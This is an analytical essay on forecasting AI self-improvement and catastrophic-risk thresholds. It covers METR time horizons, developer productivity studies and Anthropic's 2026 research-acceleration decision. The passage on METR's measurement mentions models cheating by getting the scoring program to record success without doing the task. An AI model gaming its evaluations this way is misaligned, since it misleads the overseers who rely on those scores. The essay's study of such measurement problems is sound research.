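For some kinds of harm the arithmetic runs the other way. Imagine five different ways to cause a disaster, any one of which is sufficient. A model succeeds 5% of the time at four of them and 10% of the time at the fifth. Its average is 6%, and the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 27%. If the fifth skill rises to 80%, the average is still only 20%, but the chance of disaster is

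1 − 0.95⁴ × 0.2 ≈ 0.84.

On average, the model in this last example fails four times out of five, which could easily sound reassuring. The jaggedness index doesn't help either. The model's success rates (four of 5% and one of 80%) have the same standard deviation as those in the first version of the research example (four of 95% and one of 20%). The two models would have the same *J* if people performed alike on all the tasks and no score reached the cap. Only the full profile would show that the research model is held back by its one weakness, while this model is dangerous because of its one strength.

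Real attacks usually take several steps, so few dangers depend on a single skill, but people can supply the skills a model lacks. A group that already has money, equipment and patience may lack only one piece of expertise. If a model can provide it, the model's failures at other tasks don't protect anyone. This is why evaluators test cyber and biological abilities separately. An AI acting alone would need more of the skills itself, but it still wouldn't need unrelated ones such as reading clocks.

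### Whether gaps delay a threshold or hide it

Many people who doubt that self-improvement is close point to these weaknesses. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour well-defined tasks because they must be marked mechanically, and that real work is much messier. From company data, he estimates that models reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests. On this view, the weaknesses are the main reason AI has not automated research, and each takes time to fix.

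That argument is strong for the present but weaker on how long the delay will last, because the gaps inside companies are narrowing too. Between March and October 2026, OpenAI's estimate of how often agents complete research tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. An argument made in March that cited ARC-AGI-3 as proof of a basic limitation would have failed about six months later.

Yudkowsky and Soares draw the opposite lesson, that an AI with one missing skill may be much closer to a threshold than it looks. The five-skill example shows how that could happen. Mowshowitz reports that METR's study of Anthropic saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, which gives this reading some support. But Anthropic had the bottleneck analysis redacted, so outsiders can't check whether METR looked hard at judgement. Mother Jones' *The AI safety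 community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) also points out that the study measured the doubled pace by scores on well-specified tests. AI is strongest on such tasks. If judgement is the bottleneck in research, Anthropic's models could improve twice as fast on these tests while the company's ability to do research without people improved much more slowly.

Both readings hold in the five-skill example, where the weak skill delays success and the average hides how much would change if that skill improved. The important questions are how quickly the weakest necessary skill is improving and whether anyone is measuring it separately. If METR had a good test for that skill, people could watch its score rise from 20% to 90% and would expect the jump in joint success.

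Uneven performance also delays self-improvement more than it delays misuse. An AI that builds its successor alone has to do all the necessary work at least passably, so one persistent weakness can hold it back for years. Someone who uses AI to cause harm can give it the tasks it does well and do the rest themselves. Evidence of uneven performance should therefore make us more doubtful that full self-improvement is imminent, but no less concerned about what a current system could help a person do.

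Forecasters of self-improvement would most like to know how fast AI research judgement is improving. METR rated models on designing evaluations twice, a year apart, and the rating rose from clearly below its bar to borderline above it. If the next step is as large, models might soon propose evaluations that METR wants to run. But nobody knows how far apart those ratings are on a numerical scale, and two ratings can't show whether progress is speeding up or levelling off.

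## Extrapolating task length to a threshold

METR has far more data on task length than on judgement, including time horizons for models going back to 2019. These horizons are measured in hours of human work, so a forecaster can pick a longer task, count the doublings needed to reach it and calculate a date. The current horizon and the doubling time come from data, although the data are thin for the best models. But the forecaster has to choose how long a task AI must manage before it can improve itself or kill on a large scale, because METR's measurements don't determine that length.

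### How METR measures a time horizon

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It pays people with relevant experience to do tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. The length of a task is usually the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average does. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long (√(1 × 4)), while the ordinary average would be two and a half.

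Each model then attempts every task six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. METR fits a curve to the results, with the chance of success falling as tasks get longer. For a task of length *t*, that chance is

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*).

Here *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and *b* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve gives an 80% success rate, or *h*/4^(1/*b*).

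These two horizons can be far apart. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Those values imply a *b* of about 0.58, so the model's odds of success fall by a third each time task length doubles. The same curve would put its 99% horizon at about seven seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

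METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against several misreadings. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, and the AI usually finishes them several times faster. Nor does the AI have an even chance at every two-hour task. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR timed were new to each project, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code might be much faster.

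### Why long horizons are uncertain

Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the set METR introduced in January 2026 take people eight hours or more. METR measured human times for five of those 31 and estimated the others.

A model's limit gets harder to measure as models improve. To find it, METR needs tasks that the model can do and longer ones that it can't, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. The journalist Timothy B. Lee reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) that METR's central estimate of the model's time horizon was 12 hours, but the interval around it ran from 5 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, AI would need about 15 months to get from the bottom of that range to the top. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate, which then stood at 14.5 hours, to eight or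 20.

Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take the work, because they might have to leave their jobs.

How METR scores cheating can affect the estimate even more. A model cheats when it gets the scoring program to record a success without doing the task. Counting such runs as successes rather than failures raises the horizon. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was either 11 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating. Adding tasks wouldn't close this gap of more than four doublings unless the model also stopped cheating.

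In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 16 hours or more, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In November, Kinniment and colleagues extended the range of task lengths in an update whose full title describes the relevant abilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, the update added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the original set. However, an estimated human time is weaker evidence than a measured one.

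The trend is better established than any single point on it. The pseudonymous *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) reran METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons themselves changed much more. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

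This partly answers Witkin's objection that METR bases its results on a very small and biased sample of people. If those people are all too fast or too slow by the same factor, every horizon is wrong by that factor, but the doubling time is still right. The doubling time would be wrong if METR had used stronger people on the harder tasks. Those tasks would then look shorter than they are, and METR would be understating recent progress. ErnestScribbler would need more data from METR to check whether this happened.

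A more serious problem is that METR's curve assumes each doubling of the time a human needs makes a task harder for AI by the same amount, which may not be true. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and refitted the results for 26 AI systems. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI, while outside that range difficulty rose fairly steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

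Claude Opus 3 had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2024, so some of the rapid growth since then may have come from models crossing this easy range of task lengths. If so, a doubling time calculated from 2024 onward is too short to predict later growth. The longest tasks in the set that Fithian used take people about 30 hours, so his results can't show whether difficulty keeps rising steadily for longer tasks.

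### Choosing the length that counts

Suppose that AI could run its own research once it can do tasks that take a person a year of full-time work, or about 2,000 hours. If the current horizon is *h*, the threshold is *H* and the horizon doubles every *D* months, the wait is

*D* × log₂(*H*/*h*).

With a current horizon of 16 hours, the year-long task is log₂(2,000/16) ≈ 7 doublings away. METR originally found that *D* was about seven months over the period since 2019, possibly falling to four months in 2024. With its January 2026 tasks, it found 89 days for the period since 2024. The table shows how long it would take to reach several possible thresholds.

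| Task length chosen as the threshold | Doublings from 16 hours | Wait if *D* is 89 days | Wait if *D* is 4 months | Wait if *D* is 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month (160 hours) | 3.3 | 10 months | 13 months | 23 months |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 7.0 | 20 months | 28 months | 49 months |
| Three years (6,000 hours) | 8.6 | 25 months | 34 months | 60 months |
| A hundred years (200,000 hours) | 13.6 | 40 months | 54 months | 95 months |

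Counting from spring 2026, AI would manage year-long tasks around the end of 2027, the middle of 2028 or the spring of 2030.

Estimates of how long a task self-improvement requires can differ widely without changing the forecast date much. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, setting the threshold at three years of work instead of one adds only about six months, and even a hundredfold error adds just over two years. The doubling time has a larger effect, since changing it from four months to seven delays the year-long task by 21 months.

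This argument is the best case for using time horizons to locate a threshold, because it seems to work without knowing the threshold precisely. But it assumes that the threshold is a task length. If AI mainly lacks the judgement to choose worthwhile research, it might reach a horizon of 2,000 hours on tasks with checkable answers and still be unable to run a research programme. In that case, no number of doublings in the time horizon would give the right date.

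It's also unclear what counts as a year-long task. METR wouldn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. It means something like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. A year of AI research includes some work like that, but also many small jobs that AI could do in parallel. A company might therefore automate most of its research using AI with a time horizon well below 2,000 hours, or fail to do so even with a horizon well above that.

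The estimate also depends on the required success rate. Naam puts the 80% horizon of Mythos Preview at four hours. Reaching the year-long task from there would take nine doublings, or 36 months at the four-month rate, instead of the 28 months from the 50% horizon. A 50% success rate could be enough for a company that can cheaply check and repeat the AI's work, but presumably not for one that wants to leave an AI alone for a year.

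Nobody has proposed a convincing task length as the threshold for lethal capability. The UK AI Security Institute tracks a similar trend in hacking tasks, but a long hacking task isn't necessarily deadly, and the length of a programming task has no known relation to the help someone would need to make a biological weapon.

### Whether the trend will hold

METR fitted three kinds of curve to task-length results for models released between 2019 and March 2025. An exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity by a particular date. METR also rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no sign of a slowdown. That is sensible for describing the past, but the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, as METR notes, so the data can't show when growth might level off.

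Some people expect task length to grow faster than exponentially. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd gives the usual reason, which is that an AI that can plan and correct its mistakes well enough for tasks of several weeks should also be able to handle tasks of several months. A reader replied that people don't work this way, since a junior developer who can build a major feature in a few weeks isn't automatically as good as a senior developer at guiding a million-line project. The reply is persuasive about people, but an AI may not have the same difficulties as a junior developer.

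Small changes in the doubling time add up. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, seven doublings take about 21 months, instead of 28 at a constant pace. If each takes 10% longer, they take about 38 months. If doubling times kept shrinking by 10%, even an endless series of doublings would be over within 40 months.

*METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons are now growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It expects a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable fraction of spending on computing. Without buying more chips, a developer that uses 1% of its computing for this kind of training can increase the amount tenfold, but one that uses 50% can only double it.

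Todd expected Mythos Preview, based on its other scores, to have a 50% horizon of about 40 hours and an 80% horizon of about six hours. To tell whether progress was speeding up, he advised readers to watch whether METR confirmed the six-hour figure, which would have meant six months of progress in two months. If Naam's figure of four hours is right, the 80% horizon fell short of Todd's estimate by a little over half a doubling. This weakens the case for a sudden acceleration at that point, though METR tested an early version of the model.

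Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work, as the gap for visual computer use showed. METR considers much of its data on other fields less robust, but it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If the horizon for a necessary skill were a thousandth of the one for software, it would have to double ten times to reach today's software horizon, which would take 40 months at the four-month rate. A forecast for software therefore applies to AI research only if research doesn't depend on a skill with a much shorter horizon.

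Naam argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is already large for research itself. The 80% horizons that benchmarks imply for current models were 33 times as long as his estimates from real work at OpenAI, and 41 times as long at Google. If horizons for real work grew as fast as METR's, they would lag by only about five doublings, or 20 months at the four-month rate. Naam says they are growing much more slowly, so the gap is widening.

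The disagreement depends partly on which success rate people look at. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A curve like METR's, drawn through the two figures for each month, puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, not far from METR's trend. But the 80% horizon on the same curves rises only from about 13 minutes to 16.

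Two figures are too few to fit a curve properly, and the 80% values lie far outside the range the figures cover. Even so, the calculation shows how the same data could support both sides. Agents became much more likely to finish a long task, which helps a researcher who can check the result and try again. They may have become only slightly more dependable on short tasks, and an AI running its own research for months would need to be dependable.

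### Why forecasters disagree

Even a forecast of the horizon alone, without a threshold, can go wrong quickly. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, predicted the longest 50% horizon that METR would have measured by the end of the year. The record was then about five hours. Her median was 24 hours, and she gave a 60% chance that the figure would be between 15 and 40 hours. By early March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. Measured in doublings, that was more than half the growth she had expected for the whole year. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she wrote that she didn't take the exact figure literally but that her forecasts for software engineering already seemed much too conservative.

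Forecasts of self-improvement or human-level AI vary far more. The AI Futures Project is among the groups that expect it soonest. In its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, AI could do software tasks by late 2026 that take people months. The group later became more cautious, then moved its forecasts earlier again after METR's report on Anthropic. Eli Lifland moved his forecast for automated AI research from about 2030 to 2027, which cut the expected wait from roughly three years to one. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that the intelligence explosion would apparently happen "in 2027 after all", according to Mother Jones. Cotra thought some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Mother Jones adds that most people who worry about such outcomes think the extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months.

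In spring 2026, Todd thought that something like human-level AI and an intelligence explosion would probably arrive in three to four years if existing trends continued, and could arrive in one to two if the trends accelerated. *METR Time Horizons* gives a median of three years for human-level AI.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey of experts and people with strong forecasting records, reports much later dates. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If AGI does arrive by then, the median date is 2050, so the implied chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%.

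Much of the difference comes from definitions. The institute's panel was asked about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, while Lifland's forecast is about AI that only has to be able to do AI research. A system could take over that research long before it met the institute's standard in family law or school counselling. Someone could therefore expect automated AI research in 2027 and the institute's AGI many years later without contradiction, though they would have to explain why a system so capable at research took so long to learn the other jobs.

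The effect of definitions is clearer on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts. In July 2026, its forecasters expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. Around 1,800 people had answered one question and 1,900 the other, all with access to the same news and benchmark charts, so most of the four-year gap must come from how the questions define the two milestones.

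Lifland's forecast changed by three years because he changed his mind about the evidence. Definitions can't account for the change, since he was forecasting the same thing before and after. The forecasters also hadn't all seen the same evidence. The institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026, and the Metaculus figures are from July, so both came before METR's report on Anthropic. A new survey might give earlier dates even if nobody changed their definition. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

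Naam and Todd both accept that METR's time horizons have risen exponentially, but Todd treats them as especially relevant to whether AI can speed up its own development, while Naam thinks figures from real work should replace them. Mowshowitz says METR's report led many people to expect earlier dates but changed his own view only slightly, because he had already concluded from public information and the companies' warnings that progress was speeding up.

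Forecasters could make these disagreements easier to sort out by publishing, with each date, the horizon they expect at the end of 2027 and the horizon they think would be enough for AI to run its own research. METR could settle a disagreement about the 2027 horizon by measuring it, if it had enough long tasks. But if forecasters agreed on that horizon and were still twenty years apart on self-improvement, more measurements of task length would do little to resolve their disagreement.

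## Whether higher scores show up as faster research

Forecasters who rely on task length usually assume that a model that can do longer tasks will also speed up the people who use it. Researchers have tested this mostly on programmers, whose work leaves detailed records. Programmers produce more code with AI, but much of that gain doesn't carry over into useful software.

### A trial that better models made harder to run

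METR (2026) revisits a randomised trial that it ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (interval 2% to 39%). Yet the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.4 (1.19 × 1.2).

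This error matters because AI companies also ask their staff how much AI helps. Anthropic cited METR's work when it discounted the fourfold gain that its own researchers had reported. Dividing that gain by 1.4 would leave just under threefold, but nobody knows whether AI researchers with newer tools misjudge their speed by the same factor. People may also think first of the tasks that AI shortened most and overlook the ones that now fill their day.

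The slowdown result is out of date, because the models in that trial were far weaker than today's. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less time, with a confidence interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

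METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low, because the trial tended to miss the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks that METR assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any single task had taken.

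This kind of selection can hide most of an effect. Suppose AI saves 5% of the time on seven of a developer's ten equally long tasks and 50% on the other three. The true saving is 18.5%, but if the developer withholds those three tasks, the trial will measure only 5%. In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the pseudonymous blogger TFD (2026) estimated a 6% speedup across METR's whole sample and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers therefore seem to have had some ability to predict where AI would help, which makes it more likely that the missing tasks would have shown larger gains.

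METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models probably speed developers up materially, but this type of trial no longer measures the effect well. As models improve, fewer programmers will agree to work without them, even for pay.

### From written code to software that people use

Company records avoid the problem of volunteers who drop out. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before merging it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many.

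AI may not explain all of that rise. To isolate its effect, He et al. compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, relative to colleagues in the same months. Their preferred estimate is a gain of 1.46 times. About 12% came as soon as a developer started using AI, and most of the rest built up over months of use. This estimate is still uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them.

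Anthropic released three new models during the study, and two of them, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, were reputed to be large advances in programming. He and colleagues looked for a jump in output after each release. As a check, they also tested for a jump after an invented release in August 2025, and its apparent effect was as large as those of the real releases. Better models may well have helped, but these data can't show that higher benchmark scores increased output.

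The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers covered most of the rest. Developers didn't undo a larger share of changes than before, which is some reassurance about quality, but problems such as hard-to-maintain code take longer to appear.

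A similar pattern exists in AI development. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects from 224 organisations, many of them prominent AI developers. Humans typically reviewed changes with traces of AI use less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, so a few very prolific people may account for it.

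A merged pull request is only a step towards a product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) also measures the later steps, using records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. It compares each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The tools ranged from autocomplete to agents that work on their own. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting all of them.

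| Measure of output | Level compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved batches of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. Either the extra apps are poor or people haven't found them yet, and the data don't show which.

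The narrowing from 17.3 to 1.3 implies an elasticity of substitution of about 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work that follows, well below the 0.61 in Tadepalli's model of AI research. If 0.25 applied to AI research, automating 80% of research tasks could speed it up at most about 8.5 times, rather than 62 times. It may not apply, since releasing software differs from doing research, and the study compares people who chose to adopt AI with people who hadn't. Releases may also contain more than they used to, in which case 1.3 understates the gain.

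### Research questions without a score

AI research also involves choosing hypotheses and deciding what would count as evidence. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested the whole process with what they call shadow evaluations. For each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, they gave the central question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and extra computing for experiments. The papers' own authors then graded what the agents wrote.

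The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. This surprised most of the project's collaborators, since nine of the 11 who answered had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. But the human authors scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents began with hypotheses that the authors found reasonable and close to their own early ideas. They tested these on small, artificial or hand-picked data and gave up on them too soon. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The agents could consult an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. They mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach, and both finished with more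 than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two questions with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software. The model spent the whole $3,000 budget in just over two days and failed in much the same ways.

With only two questions, an agent that succeeds half the time would still fail both a quarter of the time. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own methods. They had also spent months on questions that the agents had six days to answer. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. Blind graders would probably still have rejected papers this weak, but the experiment can't show how often agents fail at such work.

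Anthropic reports that agents closed 97% of the gap in its experiment on supervising stronger models. That seems to conflict with these results, but those agents had a score to raise, so they could tell whether each attempt had helped. "Open-ended" can also mean different things. Anthropic says that Claude succeeded at 76% of its staff's most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, as judged by another Claude. One of those tasks was to find out why an upgrade was crashing training jobs. That takes investigation, but the engineer can see when the crashes stop, whereas a research paper has no such signal.

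### Why 52 times is not a research speedup

On Anthropic's test of speeding up training code, the average speedup rose from about 3 times to about 52 times in under a year, but the pace of the company's research changed far less. In April 2026, the company said AI's contribution fell well short of doubling its overall progress, and in August it still estimated the acceleration at less than 2 times.

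In a footnote, Anthropic warns against reading the result of 52 as a real-world training speedup, because it depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. In METR's NanoGPT experiment, where people had already heavily optimised the starting code, even the best models gained no more than about 1.5%. The training code that a leading AI company uses is presumably closer to METR's starting code. Anthropic's task is still useful for comparing successive Claude models, since each gets the same code.

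The starting point also affects Anthropic's test of research judgement, since Mythos Preview's 64% win rate applies only to moments when the researcher had taken a detour. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had already chosen well, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. A company would need to know how often each kind of moment occurs to estimate how much better its research would be with the model in charge.

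### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic's staff merged about eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what this implies for research. He treats a researcher's output *Y* as a combination of code, *c*, and everything else, *o*, such as planning experiments and interpreting them:

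Y = c^β × o^(1−β)

*β* is the share of their time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If the amount of code grows by a factor of *M* and other work stays the same, output grows by a factor of *M^β*. If researchers spent half their time on coding and now produce 8 times as much code, output grows by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Kwa calls this factor researcher uplift, meaning that AI is as useful as having every researcher work 2.8 times as fast.

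Extra code is worth little if the other work can't keep up, so Kwa also used a more general model in which the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work can vary. If the two substitute poorly, researchers should shift time from coding to other work. For total code to have grown eightfold despite that shift, AI must have made coding much faster.

| Elasticity | Implied speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
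|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift hardly changes from row to row. Kwa doubts that the elasticity is below 0.5, because Anthropic's researchers would then have to be spending less than 17% of their time coding. And if extra code were useless without more of the other work, code output could have at most doubled. When Kwa allows AI to speed up unimportant code more than important code, the uplift is still between 2.33 and 2.66.

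The argument is clever because it gives a fairly precise answer without requiring a value for the elasticity. But it assumes that researchers write extra code only when it is worth their time, and that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one. Kwa acknowledges that both assumptions could be wrong and that some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

The new code may just be longer for the same work. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold rise by a middle value of 1.83 leaves about 4.4, which lowers Kwa's estimate of the uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08. Some of the code may also be barely useful. Kwa says that people at METR now generate things they would never have written by hand, such as a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks. If AI code is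 1.5 times as long as it needs to be, and half of the rest adds almost nothing, the eightfold rise shrinks to about 2.7-fold and the uplift to about 1.6.

Kwa replies that wordiness can't explain most of the recent growth. Code per person was 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period, and the newer models don't seem much wordier. This answers the wordiness objection well, but it doesn't address barely useful code, which people are likely to produce more of as coding gets easier.

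The GitHub data allow a rough check on the method. Lines of code there rose 17.3-fold. Kwa's simple formula, again assuming that developers spend half their time coding, predicts that output would rise about 4.2-fold, but releases rose only 1.3-fold. The formula gives 1.3 only if coding took up about 9% of developers' time. Releases aren't a measure of research, and Anthropic's researchers may choose their work more carefully than the average GitHub developer. Even so, a gap this wide is a strong reason to distrust estimates that start from lines of code.

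Kwa's own central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5. He adds that his model ignores any help AI may give with the other work. If AI made that work 1.3 times as productive, the simple estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

Research speeds up by less than researcher uplift, because experiments also need computing power. Kwa uses a rough estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. If computing power stays constant, an uplift of 2.83 speeds up research by a factor of 1.77, and an uplift of 1.6 by a factor of only 1.3. Doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5. Eight times as much code is therefore compatible with Anthropic's statement that AI had sped up its progress by less than a factor of 2, but nobody could tell from the amount of code alone whether the true factor was 1.3 or 1.8.

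### Newer models and organisations that adapt

Speeding up one part of research doesn't determine how much research as a whole speeds up. If that part was the only bottleneck, nearly all of the gain may carry over until something else becomes the limit. Otherwise, work may mostly pile up at the next stage. Experiments on a single task can't distinguish these cases, and studies of whole organisations can do so only for the organisation and period they cover.

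People who expect faster progress can reply that these studies describe the past. The data from the software company and from GitHub end in the first half of 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models than the ones Kirgis and colleagues tested. The team could not test Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. They plan to repeat the experiment with newer models. METR's tests of judgement also show some improvement over the past year, so a rejection from the summer of 2026 is weak evidence about 2027.

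Organisations also change. At the company that He and colleagues studied, developers doubled their output only after about nine months of using AI. The researchers compare this to the spread of computers from the 1970s to the 1990s, which raised productivity only once firms had reorganised their work. Anthropic is already adapting by having Claude review every proposed code change, after human review became a bottleneck. By the company's own analysis, these reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

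Anthropic also argues that most AI progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that major new ideas arrive years apart. If so, agents could speed up research a great deal without writing a paper that NeurIPS would accept. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the skills they tested may not be the ones that matter most for self-improvement.

These replies are good reasons to expect larger gains than the studies found, but they also make it harder to predict from benchmark scores when research will speed up. If people need nine months to get the full benefit of a tool, and time horizons double every four months, models' horizons will have more than quadrupled by the time that benefit is fully visible. Research could also speed up sharply without any change in scores, if a company clears a bottleneck that was holding back the models it already had.

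## Anthropic's 2026 decision that it had met its research-acceleration threshold

Outsiders can't directly see whether research inside an AI company has sped up. METR saw more than outsiders usually do in an 11-week study of Anthropic that ended on 29 October 2026. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and on 10 November the company told investors that it had met its own threshold for research acceleration. Much of the public evidence consists of benchmark scores. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found more informative than those scores. Anthropic also based its decision partly on what it expected from its next models.

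### A threshold with two routes, and a survey of 16 people

Anthropic's threshold is met if a model could replace its research staff, or if the company's pace of progress doubles and AI is plausibly a substantial cause. Evaluators could in principle test whether a single model can replace the staff, but the pace of progress is a measure of the whole company and also depends on staff, computing power and the other models in use.

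Before this policy took effect in July, Anthropic argued in its February risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In May, METR criticised the argument, especially its reliance on a survey of 16 staff members. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them, and cited its own research on how badly people estimate AI's help. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. Even if the other 15 people had all said no, the result would be consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with up to about 18% of similar staff saying yes.

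METR agreed that the risk was very low, but for other reasons. Its own tests since the release of Opus 4.6 suggested that the model couldn't automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so. That is reasonable evidence about a model people have used for three months, but it couldn't have helped anyone decide whether to release the model, because it came after the release.

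METR's other main objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that research could speed up greatly before AI can do all of it. The policy's pace route covers this case. METR also asked for leading indicators, measures that would change before the danger arrived.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes to the company's policy. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, but did not believe AI had doubled its pace. Anthropic was less confident than before that the speedup was below twofold, because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate.

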